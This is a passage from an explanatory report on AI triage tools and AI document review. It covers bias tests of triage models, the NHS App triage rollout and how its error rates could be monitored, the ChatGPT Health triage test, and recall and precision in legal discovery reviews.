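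The company that sells the tool had a large part in this research. Three of the equity paper's seven authors, Hinson, Levin and Steinhart, list Beckman Coulter as an affiliation, and Levin and Steinhart led the data analysis. According to the paper, no research grant funded the work and the authors have no additional conflicts of interest. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of the tool, has eight authors, four of whom work for Beckman Coulter's parent company, Danaher, or for another Danaher business. These ties make an independent check more valuable, though they don't show that the results are wrong, and a company's staff may know its system best. The equity paper's data contain protected health information, and Yale University's review board controls access, so an outside team could not simply download the records and repeat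 the analysis.

### General language models and one added detail

A general-purpose model can rate patients' urgency without training on triage records. In a 2024 test reported by Healthcare Dive, one such model read pairs of patient histories and picked the more urgent patient 89 per cent of the time, about as well as a doctor did on a subset of the pairs. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier two-patient test of this kind for using notes that staff wrote later, which a triage nurse would not have.

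General models do less well with only the information available at triage. When Lee and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 cases from the Boston hospital, it chose the nurse's level 57 per cent of the time. Performance improved most when software added 40 similar past cases to the prompt, with the levels that nurses had given them. Agreement rose to 68 per cent, and the model rated 14.3 per cent of patients as less urgent than the nurse had, down from 31.8 per cent. The most effective improvement therefore relied on the same historical decisions that a fine-tuned model learns from, including any bias in them.

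General models also assign the most urgent level less often than nurses do. In a set of cases that Young and Matthews drew from the same hospital, nurses put 16.8 per cent of patients at level 1. Google's Gemini 3 Flash put only 1.6 per cent there and rated 78 per cent of the nurses' level 1 patients as level 2. An error of that size would affect far more critically ill patients than the sex difference in Bordeaux.

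These comparisons all take the nurse's level as the correct answer. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used later outcomes instead. The university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026), describes the design. Using records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess, the researchers paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later deteriorated. Three openly available language models chose which patient in each pair should be seen first. With neutral records, all three picked the patient who would deteriorate well over half the time. The researchers then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate and repeated the test.

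*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm in every model and at both hospitals, turning the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4 per cent of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 per cent. Both figures are the highest observed, not averages. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm.

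The models may have picked up a pattern that holds on average. Someone who visits 17 times a year probably goes home after most of those visits, so a frequent visitor may be less likely than other patients to be in danger on any given day. A nurse who thinks of such patients as "frequent flyers" reasons the same way. This reasoning fails when the patient is seriously ill on the eighteenth visit, and in every pair in the study, the patient with the added label did get worse.

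Stigmatising phrases also had a larger harmful effect than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the phrases in a pair do not always describe the same facts. One pair, in UT Southwestern's account, compares an "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with a patient who has made 17 visits in 12 months. Another compares treated opioid addiction with heroin injected that day. A model has some medical reason to respond differently to the two phrases in each pair. But recent injection is, if anything, a reason for more concern, so giving that patient a lower priority is still hard to defend.

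### Why other tests find effects of sex and race

Several paired tests do find that demographic details change a model's ratings. Lee and colleagues took real cases from the Boston hospital and wrote 12 versions of each, covering two sexes and six racial groups, which made 2,280 scenarios. Five of the seven models they tested showed statistically significant differences by race. The largest was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave White men an average level of 3.05 and Native Hawaiian women 2.38, where a lower number means higher priority. Lee and colleagues write that White men were consistently the least preferred group across all models, but their averages show this for only three of the seven, and in one of those White men tie with Asian men. These preferences are mostly the opposite of the disparities researchers have found in human care, so the models can't simply have copied them from nurses.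 Lee and colleagues suggest that later safety training may have caused them.

Young and Matthews swapped the patient's sex and first name in 9,346 cases and tested five models. They report the share of pairs in which the triage level changed (f) and the ratio of changes against the woman to changes against the man (r). The net shift against women is f(r − 1)/(r + 1), which is on the same scale as the Bordeaux results.

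| Model | Pairs in which the level changed | Net shift against women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux model, French records | 8.4% | 1.1 |
| Bordeaux method, Boston records | 28.2% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | −1.8 |

The figures for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral Small are too small to distinguish from zero. Young and Matthews describe their effects as substantially larger than the Bordeaux result, but they compare a ratio with a difference in percentage points. On a common scale, only DeepSeek-V3.1 stands out. Its bias was strongest for chest pain, where the swap disadvantaged the woman in 91 cases and the man in 10.

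Much of the apparent sensitivity to sex in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Nemotron 3 Super is probably inconsistency. When the researchers removed the patient's name, age and sex, the two versions of a record should have been identical, yet DeepSeek still changed its triage level in 11.9 per cent of pairs and Nemotron in 63.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 0.5 per cent. Inconsistency should hurt men and women equally often, so the net shift is a better measure of bias than the share of changed levels. With the identifying details removed, DeepSeek's changes did split evenly between the sexes.

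DeepSeek-V3.1 also passed a test based on outcomes. Among patients it put at the same level, admission rates for women and men never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points. The cost-based score passed the same kind of calibration test when the outcome was cost. Such a test can easily miss a bias of this size. Doctors admitted 43 per cent of the patients the model put at level 3 and 58 per cent of the women it put at level 2. If 4 in every 100 women at level 3 belonged at level 2, the admission rate for women at level 3 would rise only to about 43.6 per cent.

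Jarrett's finding on race can be reconciled with Lee's because Lee's team counted any difference between groups, while Jarrett's team looked for shifts away from the patient who deteriorated. Suppose a model favours Black patients, as Lee's team found with Anthropic's Claude 3 models. If researchers add "Black" to the summary of the patient who will deteriorate, the model becomes more likely to choose that patient, which is the right answer, so Jarrett's test records no harm. The same preference would do harm if the other patient were Black.

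The form of the answer also matters, because a choice between two patients changes only when the added detail outweighs every other difference between them, while an average of triage levels across many cases can reveal much smaller shifts. Jarrett's team also looked for effects that were consistent across models, but demographic effects vary greatly between models. Alexander does not list sex among the harmless details, so that finding does not contradict the sex-swap studies.

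Adding a detail can also change a rating regardless of the detail's content. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 352 emergency visits by children, adding one phrase at a time. The prompt told the models to ignore such information. Adding that the child had made several recent emergency visits led one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give a less urgent level in 19.3 per cent of cases. Adding that the child had made none did so in 19.6 per cent. The frequent-visitor phrase therefore looks harmful when compared with the original record, but makes almost no difference when compared with its opposite. Jarrett's comparison of stigmatising and neutral wording is a useful check on the headline figures because both versions add something. A psychiatric history mostly made Qwen2.5-7B rate children as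 more urgent, the reverse of what Jarrett's team found with their patients.

Of the nine models stable enough to compare, the steadiest was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 117,000 cases with nurses' ratings. It changed its triage level after 5.3 per cent of additions, against 16.0 per cent for the original model and about 41 per cent for two much larger ones. It still responded to new information, moving every patient not already at the top level to a more urgent one when the added phrase described an active seizure. Training on nurses' decisions may have taught it which facts nurses use. This is compatible with the Bordeaux result, since a model can be unaffected by an irrelevant remark about insurance and still reproduce a bias in how nurses rate symptoms.

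Even so, some details had a small effect on the fine-tuned model. Mentioning commercial insurance led it to assign a less urgent level in 7.7 per cent of cases and a more urgent one in 0.9 per cent. Removing sex and race from the record would leave details like this in place. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested 32 patient details, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. Young and Matthews cite this work as evidence that such details can bias ratings even after explicit identifiers are removed.

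Researchers also disagree about whether asking a model to reason step by step helps. In Lee's tests, such prompts shrank the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of White men and Native Hawaiian women from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level. Young and Matthews found that they reduced agreement with nurses in all five models tested and made four of the models change their answers more often after a swap. A hospital therefore can't assume that a remedy that worked on one model will work on another.

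These studies are not fully independent. Jarrett's team, Lee and colleagues, Young and Matthews, and the American half of the Bordeaux project all used records from the same Boston hospital, so one department's patients and note-taking habits may have shaped several of the results. Jarrett recommends testing every tool against real patients' outcomes before use. A hospital that does this with its own records will still miss patients it sent home who deteriorated elsewhere.

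## One triage tool for a whole population: the NHS App

England's National Health Service (NHS) is adding an AI tool to its smartphone app that will advise people while they are still deciding where to seek care. Hospital triage models, by contrast, rank patients who have already reached an emergency department. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, the tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. A mistake by the tool can keep a patient from reaching a triage nurse who might have caught it.

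A patient describes a problem in the app, and the tool asks follow-up questions based on the answers. It may also request photos, and it writes a summary to help clinicians decide what is wrong and how urgent it is, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). The patient may get an appointment with a general practitioner (GP) or be directed to a pharmacy, a community service, self-care at home or accident and emergency (A&E), the British name for an emergency department.

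Accounts differ on whether a clinician sees every case. HTN reports that a clinician reviews the summary before anyone contacts the patient. NHS England says the tool either directs the patient to a service or passes information to clinicians. In *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, Clow and Hope (2026) write for the app's own team that AI-assisted triage will include clinical review. But they also show an early prototype in which the app questions an invented patient with a four-week cough, refers him for diagnostic tests and prompts him to book, all within a few minutes. A system that did this without waiting for a clinician would be an AI agent. If clinicians read only the cases the tool forwards, nobody checks whether it has missed an emergency among the people it sends to a pharmacy or tells to stay at home.

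### The Sussex trial and the national plan

The first trial was at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients and four sites. NHS England reports that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29 per cent and that patient satisfaction held steady. The next 200,000 patients are in London. The app had more than 39 million users at the end of 2025, according to HTN's *NHS App £160 million contract awarded to IBM* (2026), so the last step of the plan multiplies the number of eligible patients by nearly 200.

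Like the Duke Cancer Institute's pilot of a telephone agent, the trial measured how much the tool reduced pressure on the phone lines. A patient who fills in a form leaves the phone queue, but somebody may still have to read the form. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. No public figure shows how often the tool underrated an urgent problem.

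The government's case for the tool rests on demand for appointments. Patients in England often have to ring their practice at 8 a.m. to compete for that day's appointments, and according to Clow and Hope, 40 per cent of people who visit a GP or A&E could be served elsewhere. Directing them there would free appointments for those who need them most. The health secretary, James Murray, said he was certain that the technologies he had chosen would get patients to the right care faster. NHS England expects its whole £10 billion technology programme, which includes the tool, to bring £41 billion in benefits over a decade. Ragu Rajan, a GP at the Sussex practice, said the tool had given doctors time to use their judgement and had not replaced it. There is also a safety argument, because patients who give up on a jammed phone line get no triage.

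Critics mostly accept the aim but question the evidence. *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, a BMJ Group article, compares the plan with the rules for new medicines. Before the NHS adopts a medicine widely, it needs regulatory approval and a formal assessment of its value, usually with randomised trials. Lynn Woolsey of the Royal College of Nursing warned of "overly optimistic assessments" of AI's effect on productivity, as The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* reports. In a survey of 8,000 people by the Health Foundation, a think tank, 72 per cent wanted strong evidence requirements for AI tools even if the requirements delayed the tools' introduction.

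Patients who don't use the app can still contact their practice in the usual ways, and some libraries help people set it up. In the same survey, reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*, 49 per cent of respondents said they would use the app's proposed AI advice feature for non-urgent care, but only 35 per cent said so in households whose main earner was unemployed or in casual work. If that pattern holds, the tool's records will include relatively few poorer patients, and NHS England will find it harder to tell how well the tool works for them. Their access to care will also depend on whether practices keep enough staff on the phones once most requests arrive through the app.

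### Who builds the tool and who answers for its safety

NHS England's announcement doesn't name the pilot's supplier. IBM has a £160.1 million contract to help develop the app from May 2026 to March 2028, and the contract notice mentions AI triage, according to Digital Health's *IBM awarded £160m to transform NHS App into ‘health companion’* (2026). That doesn't show that IBM builds the triage software. A separate project led by the University of Oxford is testing Visiba Group's Visiba Triage at the same Sussex practice, and patients there also reach it through the NHS App. Visiba is therefore a plausible supplier of the NHS England pilot.

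The Oxford project combines the symptoms a patient types in with their medical record. Two people with the same symptoms may need very different responses, often because of their existing illnesses or medicines. But the record, like the US cost score, can understate illness in patients who have seldom seen a doctor.

For now, healthcare organisations are generally responsible for the clinical decisions they make. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, add that it remains unclear how providers, developers and regulators would share responsibility if a system acted without human review. A practice that reads the tool's summary and sends the patient home would therefore be responsible for that choice, but it is less clear who would be responsible if the tool sent a patient to a pharmacy without human review. In June 2026,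 the Medical Protection Society warned that patients could sue doctors and the NHS over mistakes made by AI tools, according to The Next Web.

The safety rules are also unsettled. Zubir Ahmed, then a health minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the government would follow the clinical safety standards in the NHS Service Standard (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2025). *Appendix 1* of the UK guidance on medical device software treats some symptom checkers as possible medical devices, which would bring them under the medical regulator. HTN reports that in research for a national commission on regulating healthcare AI, 73 per cent of respondents thought the current framework was not enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65 per cent wanted more monitoring of products already in use.

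### What the Oxford and RAND evaluation will measure

Shaw and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, are evaluating AI triage at patients' first contact with the NHS. Their nine-month study should finish by the end of January 2027, more than a year before the national deadline. They will review the literature and the products on sale, interview patients and clinicians, and shadow practice staff. In workshops, patients, professionals, officials and suppliers will describe what good AI triage would look like and how to achieve it. The team will also examine the risks of building triage into the NHS App, including wider inequality.

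The study is a process evaluation, which suits questions about how practices use a tool and which patients struggle with it. Estimating how often a tool misses an emergency would require a different design, with many cases and a record of each patient's outcome. The team will also draft a framework for monitoring safety, fairness and effects on services, which could later help with such estimates. The protocol gives three reasons for the framework: most existing research covers hospitals, symptom checkers range in accuracy from about 48 to 90 per cent, and researchers still know little about how AI triage compares with triage by people.

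The Visiba project, which runs until August 2027, will measure waiting times for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money, according to the University of Oxford. Those outcomes would show whether the system helps a busy practice, but a system could shorten waits and still rate a few very ill patients as less urgent than they are.

### A test of ChatGPT Health

Missed emergencies are hard to count, as a dispute over a commercial chatbot has shown. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their log, the underlying model was a "thinking" version of GPT-5 mini.

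The main test used 30 medical cases, each written in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as heart rate or laboratory results. Three doctors used published guidelines to decide how urgent each of the 60 vignettes was. The team then wrote 16 variants of every vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark that played down the symptoms, or adding an obstacle such as lack of insurance, which produced 960 responses. The team instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask questions first. The choices were A (stay at home), B (see a doctor within weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) and D (go to the emergency department now).

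ChatGPT Health gave a less urgent answer than D in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52 per cent. It also recommended a doctor in 65 per cent of responses to clear-cut cases that the patient could have managed at home. A national tool with that second fault would send more patients to GPs, whereas NHS England wants it to send fewer.

The 52 per cent figure comes from just four vignettes about two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people who lack insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot made no errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would cut the rate to 33 in 192, or 17 per cent. Neither figure estimates how often real users with an emergency would get the wrong advice, because the cases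 were not chosen to match the mix of emergencies that users have.

Some of the errors are still troubling. In several ketoacidosis responses, the chatbot correctly named the condition and noted that it could get worse, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers' own account, describes a similar response to asthma. One reviewer, in the published peer review file for Ramaswamy's paper, attributes the chatbot's tendency to choose the middle of the scale to the make-up of its training data. That is plausible, since most written medical advice concerns problems of moderate urgency, but the experiment did not test it.

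The study found no significant effect of race or sex. Among responses where C or D was the only right answer, the chatbot under-triaged 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 White patients, and the split between women and men was the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of race runs from about half the odds of under-triage to more than seven times the odds. The study was too small to detect a bias like the 1.1 percentage point shift in Bordeaux, which would amount to about one patient in 112. The remark playing down the symptoms did have a clear effect. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3 per cent of responses with the remark and 3.3 per cent without it.

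OpenAI welcomed the research but said that it did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the company had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it. Pulse reports that OpenAI keeps updating the model. The objection about follow-up questions is partly valid, and it would also apply to a similar test of the NHS tool, which asks them too. But such questions might not have prevented these errors, since the chatbot had already recognised ketoacidosis when it gave the wrong triage level.

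### The same cases with a different answer format

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the result came from the test itself. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and obstacles, to six models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where they work.

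The researchers presented each case in four formats. They used either the original wording or a version with the same facts that sounded more like a patient, and the model either chose a letter or answered freely. Two language models converted the free answers into letters. The last column of the table covers the four vignettes behind the 52 per cent figure.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergencies |
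|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Accuracy on all 60 vignettes hardly changed between the first format and the third, but the under-triage rate tripled. Every emergency counted as a miss in free text had been scored as a C. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. This advice was scored as a C because the scoring rules counted only the main recommendation. When asked to respond to the same message by choosing a letter, all six models chose D every time.

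The safety of the free-text advice depends on what the patient does next. Someone with a glucose meter may follow the advice and reach hospital within the hour, while someone who reads only the first line may wait until the evening. A test that ends after one answer can't show which of these will happen. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend tests with scripted replies, so that a model can ask questions before anyone scores its advice.

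The right answer for the asthma case is also disputed. The version without measurements describes a patient who can still speak in full sentences, and it leaves out the oxygen and blood-gas readings that show the danger. Ramaswamy's team still kept D as the only correct answer, but a doctor who reviewed a sample of responses for Fraile Navarro and colleagues considered C appropriate. The reference answer may therefore be wrong, as labels in training data can be. The models chose D for this vignette in only 4 of 12 attempts with the original prompt and 1 of 18 free-text answers.

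The asthma vignette with measurements is harder to explain away, because all six models sent that patient to the emergency department every time under the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health underrated the case in 13 of 16 variants, including the basic one. At least part of ChatGPT Health's poor result therefore probably reflects a weakness in the product as it stood in January. It made one error on the basic versions of the four emergencies. That 25 per cent error rate is a fairer comparison with the replication's 17 per cent than the headline figure is.

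Answer format does not shift results in a consistent direction either. In a smaller experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. An early version of their paper concluded that natural conversation improves a model's performance, but they withdrew that general claim after the larger test. They also acknowledge that a model may give different advice in each format, so their design cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

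The NHS tool avoids some of this ambiguity because it must choose a destination, which an evaluator can record directly. Evaluators would still have to agree on the right destination for each patient, and the answer could change with the questions the tool asks and how patients phrase their replies.

### One error rate at three scales

NHS England has published no error rate for its tool, so this example uses invented figures. If the tool underrated an emergency once in every 10,000 uses, and every eligible person used it once a year, the expected number of missed emergencies each year would be the number of eligible people divided by 10,000.

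| Population | Uses a year | Missed emergencies a year at 1 in 10,000 | Missed emergencies a year at 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sussex practice | 23,000 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| The London stage | 200,000 | 20 | 40 |
| All users of the app | 39 million | 3,900 | 7,800 |

The risk to each patient is the same in every row, and thousands of separate tools with the same error rate would miss just as many emergencies in total. To judge the 3,900 fairly, we would also need to know how many emergencies are missed now because receptionists don't recognise them or patients can't get through by phone, since the tool would save lives if that number were, for example, 6,000.

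Small trials can't measure such rates precisely. Suppose the Sussex practice had recorded 23,000 uses and no missed emergencies. When n independent uses produce no errors, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Here that is 1.3 in 10,000, which would mean roughly 5,000 missed emergencies a year across the whole app. The London stage would give a more precise estimate. At the invented rate, it would produce about 20 misses in a year, enough to place the true rate between about 0.6 and 1.5 in 10,000.

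Once the tool is in wide use, a central operator can detect a rise in errors that a single practice would probably miss. Suppose a software update doubles the error rate. The Sussex practice would expect 4.6 missed emergencies in the following year instead of 2.3. But even at the old rate, it would see five or more about one year in twelve by chance, so its doctors would have little reason to suspect the update. Across the whole app, missed emergencies would rise from 75 to 150 a week. Chance typically moves a weekly count of 75 by about 9 in either direction, so the increase would stand out in the first week's figures.

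The same holds for a bias against a small group. Suppose the tool misreads how 1 per cent of users describe their symptoms, for example because they write in a second language, and misses emergencies among them ten times as often. The Sussex practice has 230 such patients and would see one missed emergency among them about every four years. Nationally there would be 390 a year, compared with 39 at the ordinary rate. The pattern could appear only if someone recorded the patients' language, or whatever else they have in common.

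All of this assumes that the operator learns about the errors. The app's records would have selective labels, since no doctor examines the patients the tool sends to self-care. NHS England could link each use of the tool to later A&E visits, hospital admissions and deaths, which a single practice would struggle to do for patients who turn up at distant hospitals. Linking would still miss people who recover after a dangerous delay at home. A clinician could call back a small random sample of the self-care patients to estimate the error rate without relying on who later falls ill.

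Central control also makes faults quicker to fix. NHS England could withdraw a faulty update for everyone in a day, whereas a practice that buys its own software can only complain to the supplier or stop using it. A commercial supplier with many customers shares some of this advantage. Rapid Health's Smart Triage, another AI tool that works with the NHS App, covers about three million patients at more than 200 practices and networks of practices, according to Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App*. But under central control, a bad update also reaches everyone at once. If linking hospital records took three months, the doubled error rate would cause nearly 1,000 extra missed emergencies before the first figures arrived. Releasing each update to a small share of users first would limit that harm, though faults would take longer to show up in a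 smaller group.

An operator has to watch for false alarms as well as missed emergencies. If the tool wrongly sent one user in 100 to A&E, there would be 230 unnecessary visits a year from the Sussex practice and 390,000 from the whole app. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, the national urgent-care advice service, may deliberately send patients to a higher level of care when information is limited. The app's tool could do the same, but the more cautious it was, the less it would relieve pressure on NHS services, which is the programme's justification.

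NHS England could use the gradual expansion to measure both kinds of error against current practice. If it chose at random which areas received the tool first, it could compare deaths, emergency admissions and A&E visits there with those in areas still waiting. The comparison would include patients who never open the app, whose care may also change when their neighbours stop phoning. It has to happen before April 2028, because after that every part of England will have the tool.

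## AI document review in US lawsuits

In the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over its responsive documents, meaning those covered by the other side's requests. Each side searches its own files, so a company accused of overcharging its customers decides which of its emails the customers' lawyers will read.

This means a party to a lawsuit may be better off if its search misses the most damaging email, whereas a hospital wants its triage tool to find the sickest patients. Federal Rule 26(g) works against that incentive by requiring a lawyer to certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response.

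Some review projects involve tens of millions of documents, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *GenAI and Its Implications on the Legal Field*. At one document a minute, a single reviewer would need more than 80 working years to read ten million. Lawyers therefore often narrow the set with keyword searches, then use software to rank or sort what remains, a step lawyers call technology-assisted review (TAR).

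### Learning from lawyers or following instructions

In the older kind of TAR, lawyers mark a sample of documents as responsive or not, and the software learns from their decisions and ranks the rest (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, 2026). In a version called active learning, lawyers keep marking documents that the software selects, and the software updates the ranking based on their decisions. Because the lawyers' decisions are the labels, the software can learn their mistakes, just as a triage model can learn nurses' mistakes.

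In generative review, a language model reads each document and applies written instructions. These instructions resemble the protocol that senior lawyers write for human reviewers, which can run to dozens of pages, as *Beyond the Bar* describes. The best-known example of generative review is aiR for Review, made by the legal software company Relativity. It judges each document independently and does not learn from earlier ones, according to Relativity's *aiR for Review*. For each document, it gives a recommendation, a reason and citations to the text.

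This method avoids errors in lawyers' sample coding, but omissions in the instructions can cause it to miss relevant documents. Suppose the instructions ask for emails about a price increase that staff called "Falcon". A human reviewer may work out what Falcon means after reading a few dozen emails. Active-learning software may pick up the word once a lawyer has marked some of those emails as responsive. A model that starts afresh with each document can't learn from other emails that "Falcon goes live on Monday" is about prices, so it can reject every such email. Adding one line to the instructions would fix the problem for the whole collection, but somebody has to notice it first. Lawyers usually test their instructions on a sample, which helps only if the sample contains a Falcon email and the person checking it knows the name.

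### Recall, precision and elusion

Lawyers judge a review by three percentages. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds. Precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are responsive.

Suppose a company has 100,000 emails, of which 5,000 are responsive. Its software selects 8,000 emails, of which 4,000 are responsive. Recall is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80 per cent, and precision is 4,000 out of 8,000, or 50 per cent. The software discards the other 92,000 emails, of which 1,000 are responsive, so elusion is 1,000 out of 92,000, or 1.1 per cent.

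A low elusion rate can hide a poor search. In a second lawsuit, only 1,500 of 100,000 emails are responsive. The software again selects 8,000, but only 500 of them are responsive. It has still missed 1,000 among 92,000 discarded emails, so elusion is the same 1.1 per cent, yet recall has fallen to 33 per cent. The formula that connects them is

recall = F / (F + e × D),

where F is the number of responsive documents found, e is elusion and D is the number of documents discarded. When responsive documents are rare, F is small, and even a tiny e can mean that the search missed most of them.

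A lower cut-off usually raises recall and reduces precision. Missed documents hurt the party that asked for them, while irrelevant documents cost the producing party money if its lawyers check them before handing them over.

### The Redgrave comparison

In June 2026 Robert Keeling, Ray Mangum and colleagues at the US law firm Redgrave published *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, which directly compared the two methods on 45,004 documents from a public archive of files from the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. To be responsive, a document had to show someone following, breaking or recklessly ignoring federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a memo that merely discussed opioid sales did not count.

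The aiR review took about 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours on the other review, using Relativity's active-learning software. The team worked for the review company Cimplifi and did not know it was part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026). An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing aiR's answers and judged 73 of them responsive. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

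| | aiR | Active learning with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents selected from the 1,000 | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Responsive documents among those discarded | 9 of 776 | 26 of 880 |
| Elusion | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Although the expert read 1,000 documents, each recall figure rests on only 73. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share r measured on n documents is

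1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

With only 73 responsive documents, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way for the human team and 8 for aiR. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) gives intervals of 52.3 to 75.3 per cent for the team and 77.9 to 94.2 per cent for aiR. The intervals do not overlap, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the gap, but the size of the gap is much less certain. To cut the human team's margin to 3 points, the expert would have needed about 1,000 responsive documents, which at this rate means reading nearly 14,000.

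The intervals also account only for sampling error, not for how results might differ with another team, set of instructions or lawsuit. Cormack and Grossman point out that the opioid litigation received heavy press coverage, which may limit how far the results apply to less publicised cases. A language model's training data may have included text about the opioid cases, an advantage the model would lack in a dispute nobody has written about.

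In an earlier study, Keeling, Mangum and other colleagues tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter. Compared with human reviewers' coding, aiR had 83.9 per cent recall and 84.7 per cent precision. The two studies used different documents and benchmarks, so this precision figure and the later 29 per cent can't be combined into one estimate of aiR's accuracy.

In a summary of the 2026 study on Conventus Law, Keeling attributes the low precision partly to how rare responsive documents were. Cormack and Grossman doubt this explanation, citing public tests from 2009 in which TAR reached precision of 67 per cent or more even though only 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of emails were responsive. Those tests involved different questions and documents, though, and the legal standard in the Redgrave study may have been harder to apply.

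### Where the human review lost documents

The two recall figures measure different kinds of review. In the older workflow, a document had to pass both the software and a human reviewer, while in the aiR workflow it had to pass only the software. A second filter tends to raise precision and lower recall, whatever technology comes before it.

Cormack and Grossman therefore recalculated the results on equal terms. When the human reviewers had the final say in both workflows, active learning found 64 per cent of the responsive documents and aiR found 59.5 per cent. When the software had the final say in both, active learning found 97.2 per cent and aiR found 88 per cent. The 97.2 per cent figure overstates how well the older software performed, because it had put forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, or 76 per cent of the collection. Cormack and Grossman accept that reviewing so many would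 probably cost too much to be reasonable.

The recalculation indicates that the older workflow missed responsive documents mainly because human reviewers rejected them. The software had brought roughly 71 of the 73 responsive documents to the reviewers, who then rejected about 24 of those. The software may also have learned from the reviewers' decisions, but it put forward so much of the collection that any effect would have been hard to see.

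The team's own quality check missed the problem and put recall at 100 per cent, legal technology analyst Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*. The check followed the standard method of sampling documents that the workflow had set aside, so it could not detect responsive documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. Cameron concludes that a check must cover people and software together. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a check, in which qualified reviewers judge a random sample from the whole reviewed population without knowing the original decisions.

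Cormack and Grossman also tested an older method of their own, which they trained on 2,000 of the human team's decisions. It roughly matched aiR and agreed with the expert slightly better than the human team did. They measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both parties marked responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marked responsive. The method's overlap with the expert was 0.361 and the team's was 0.322.

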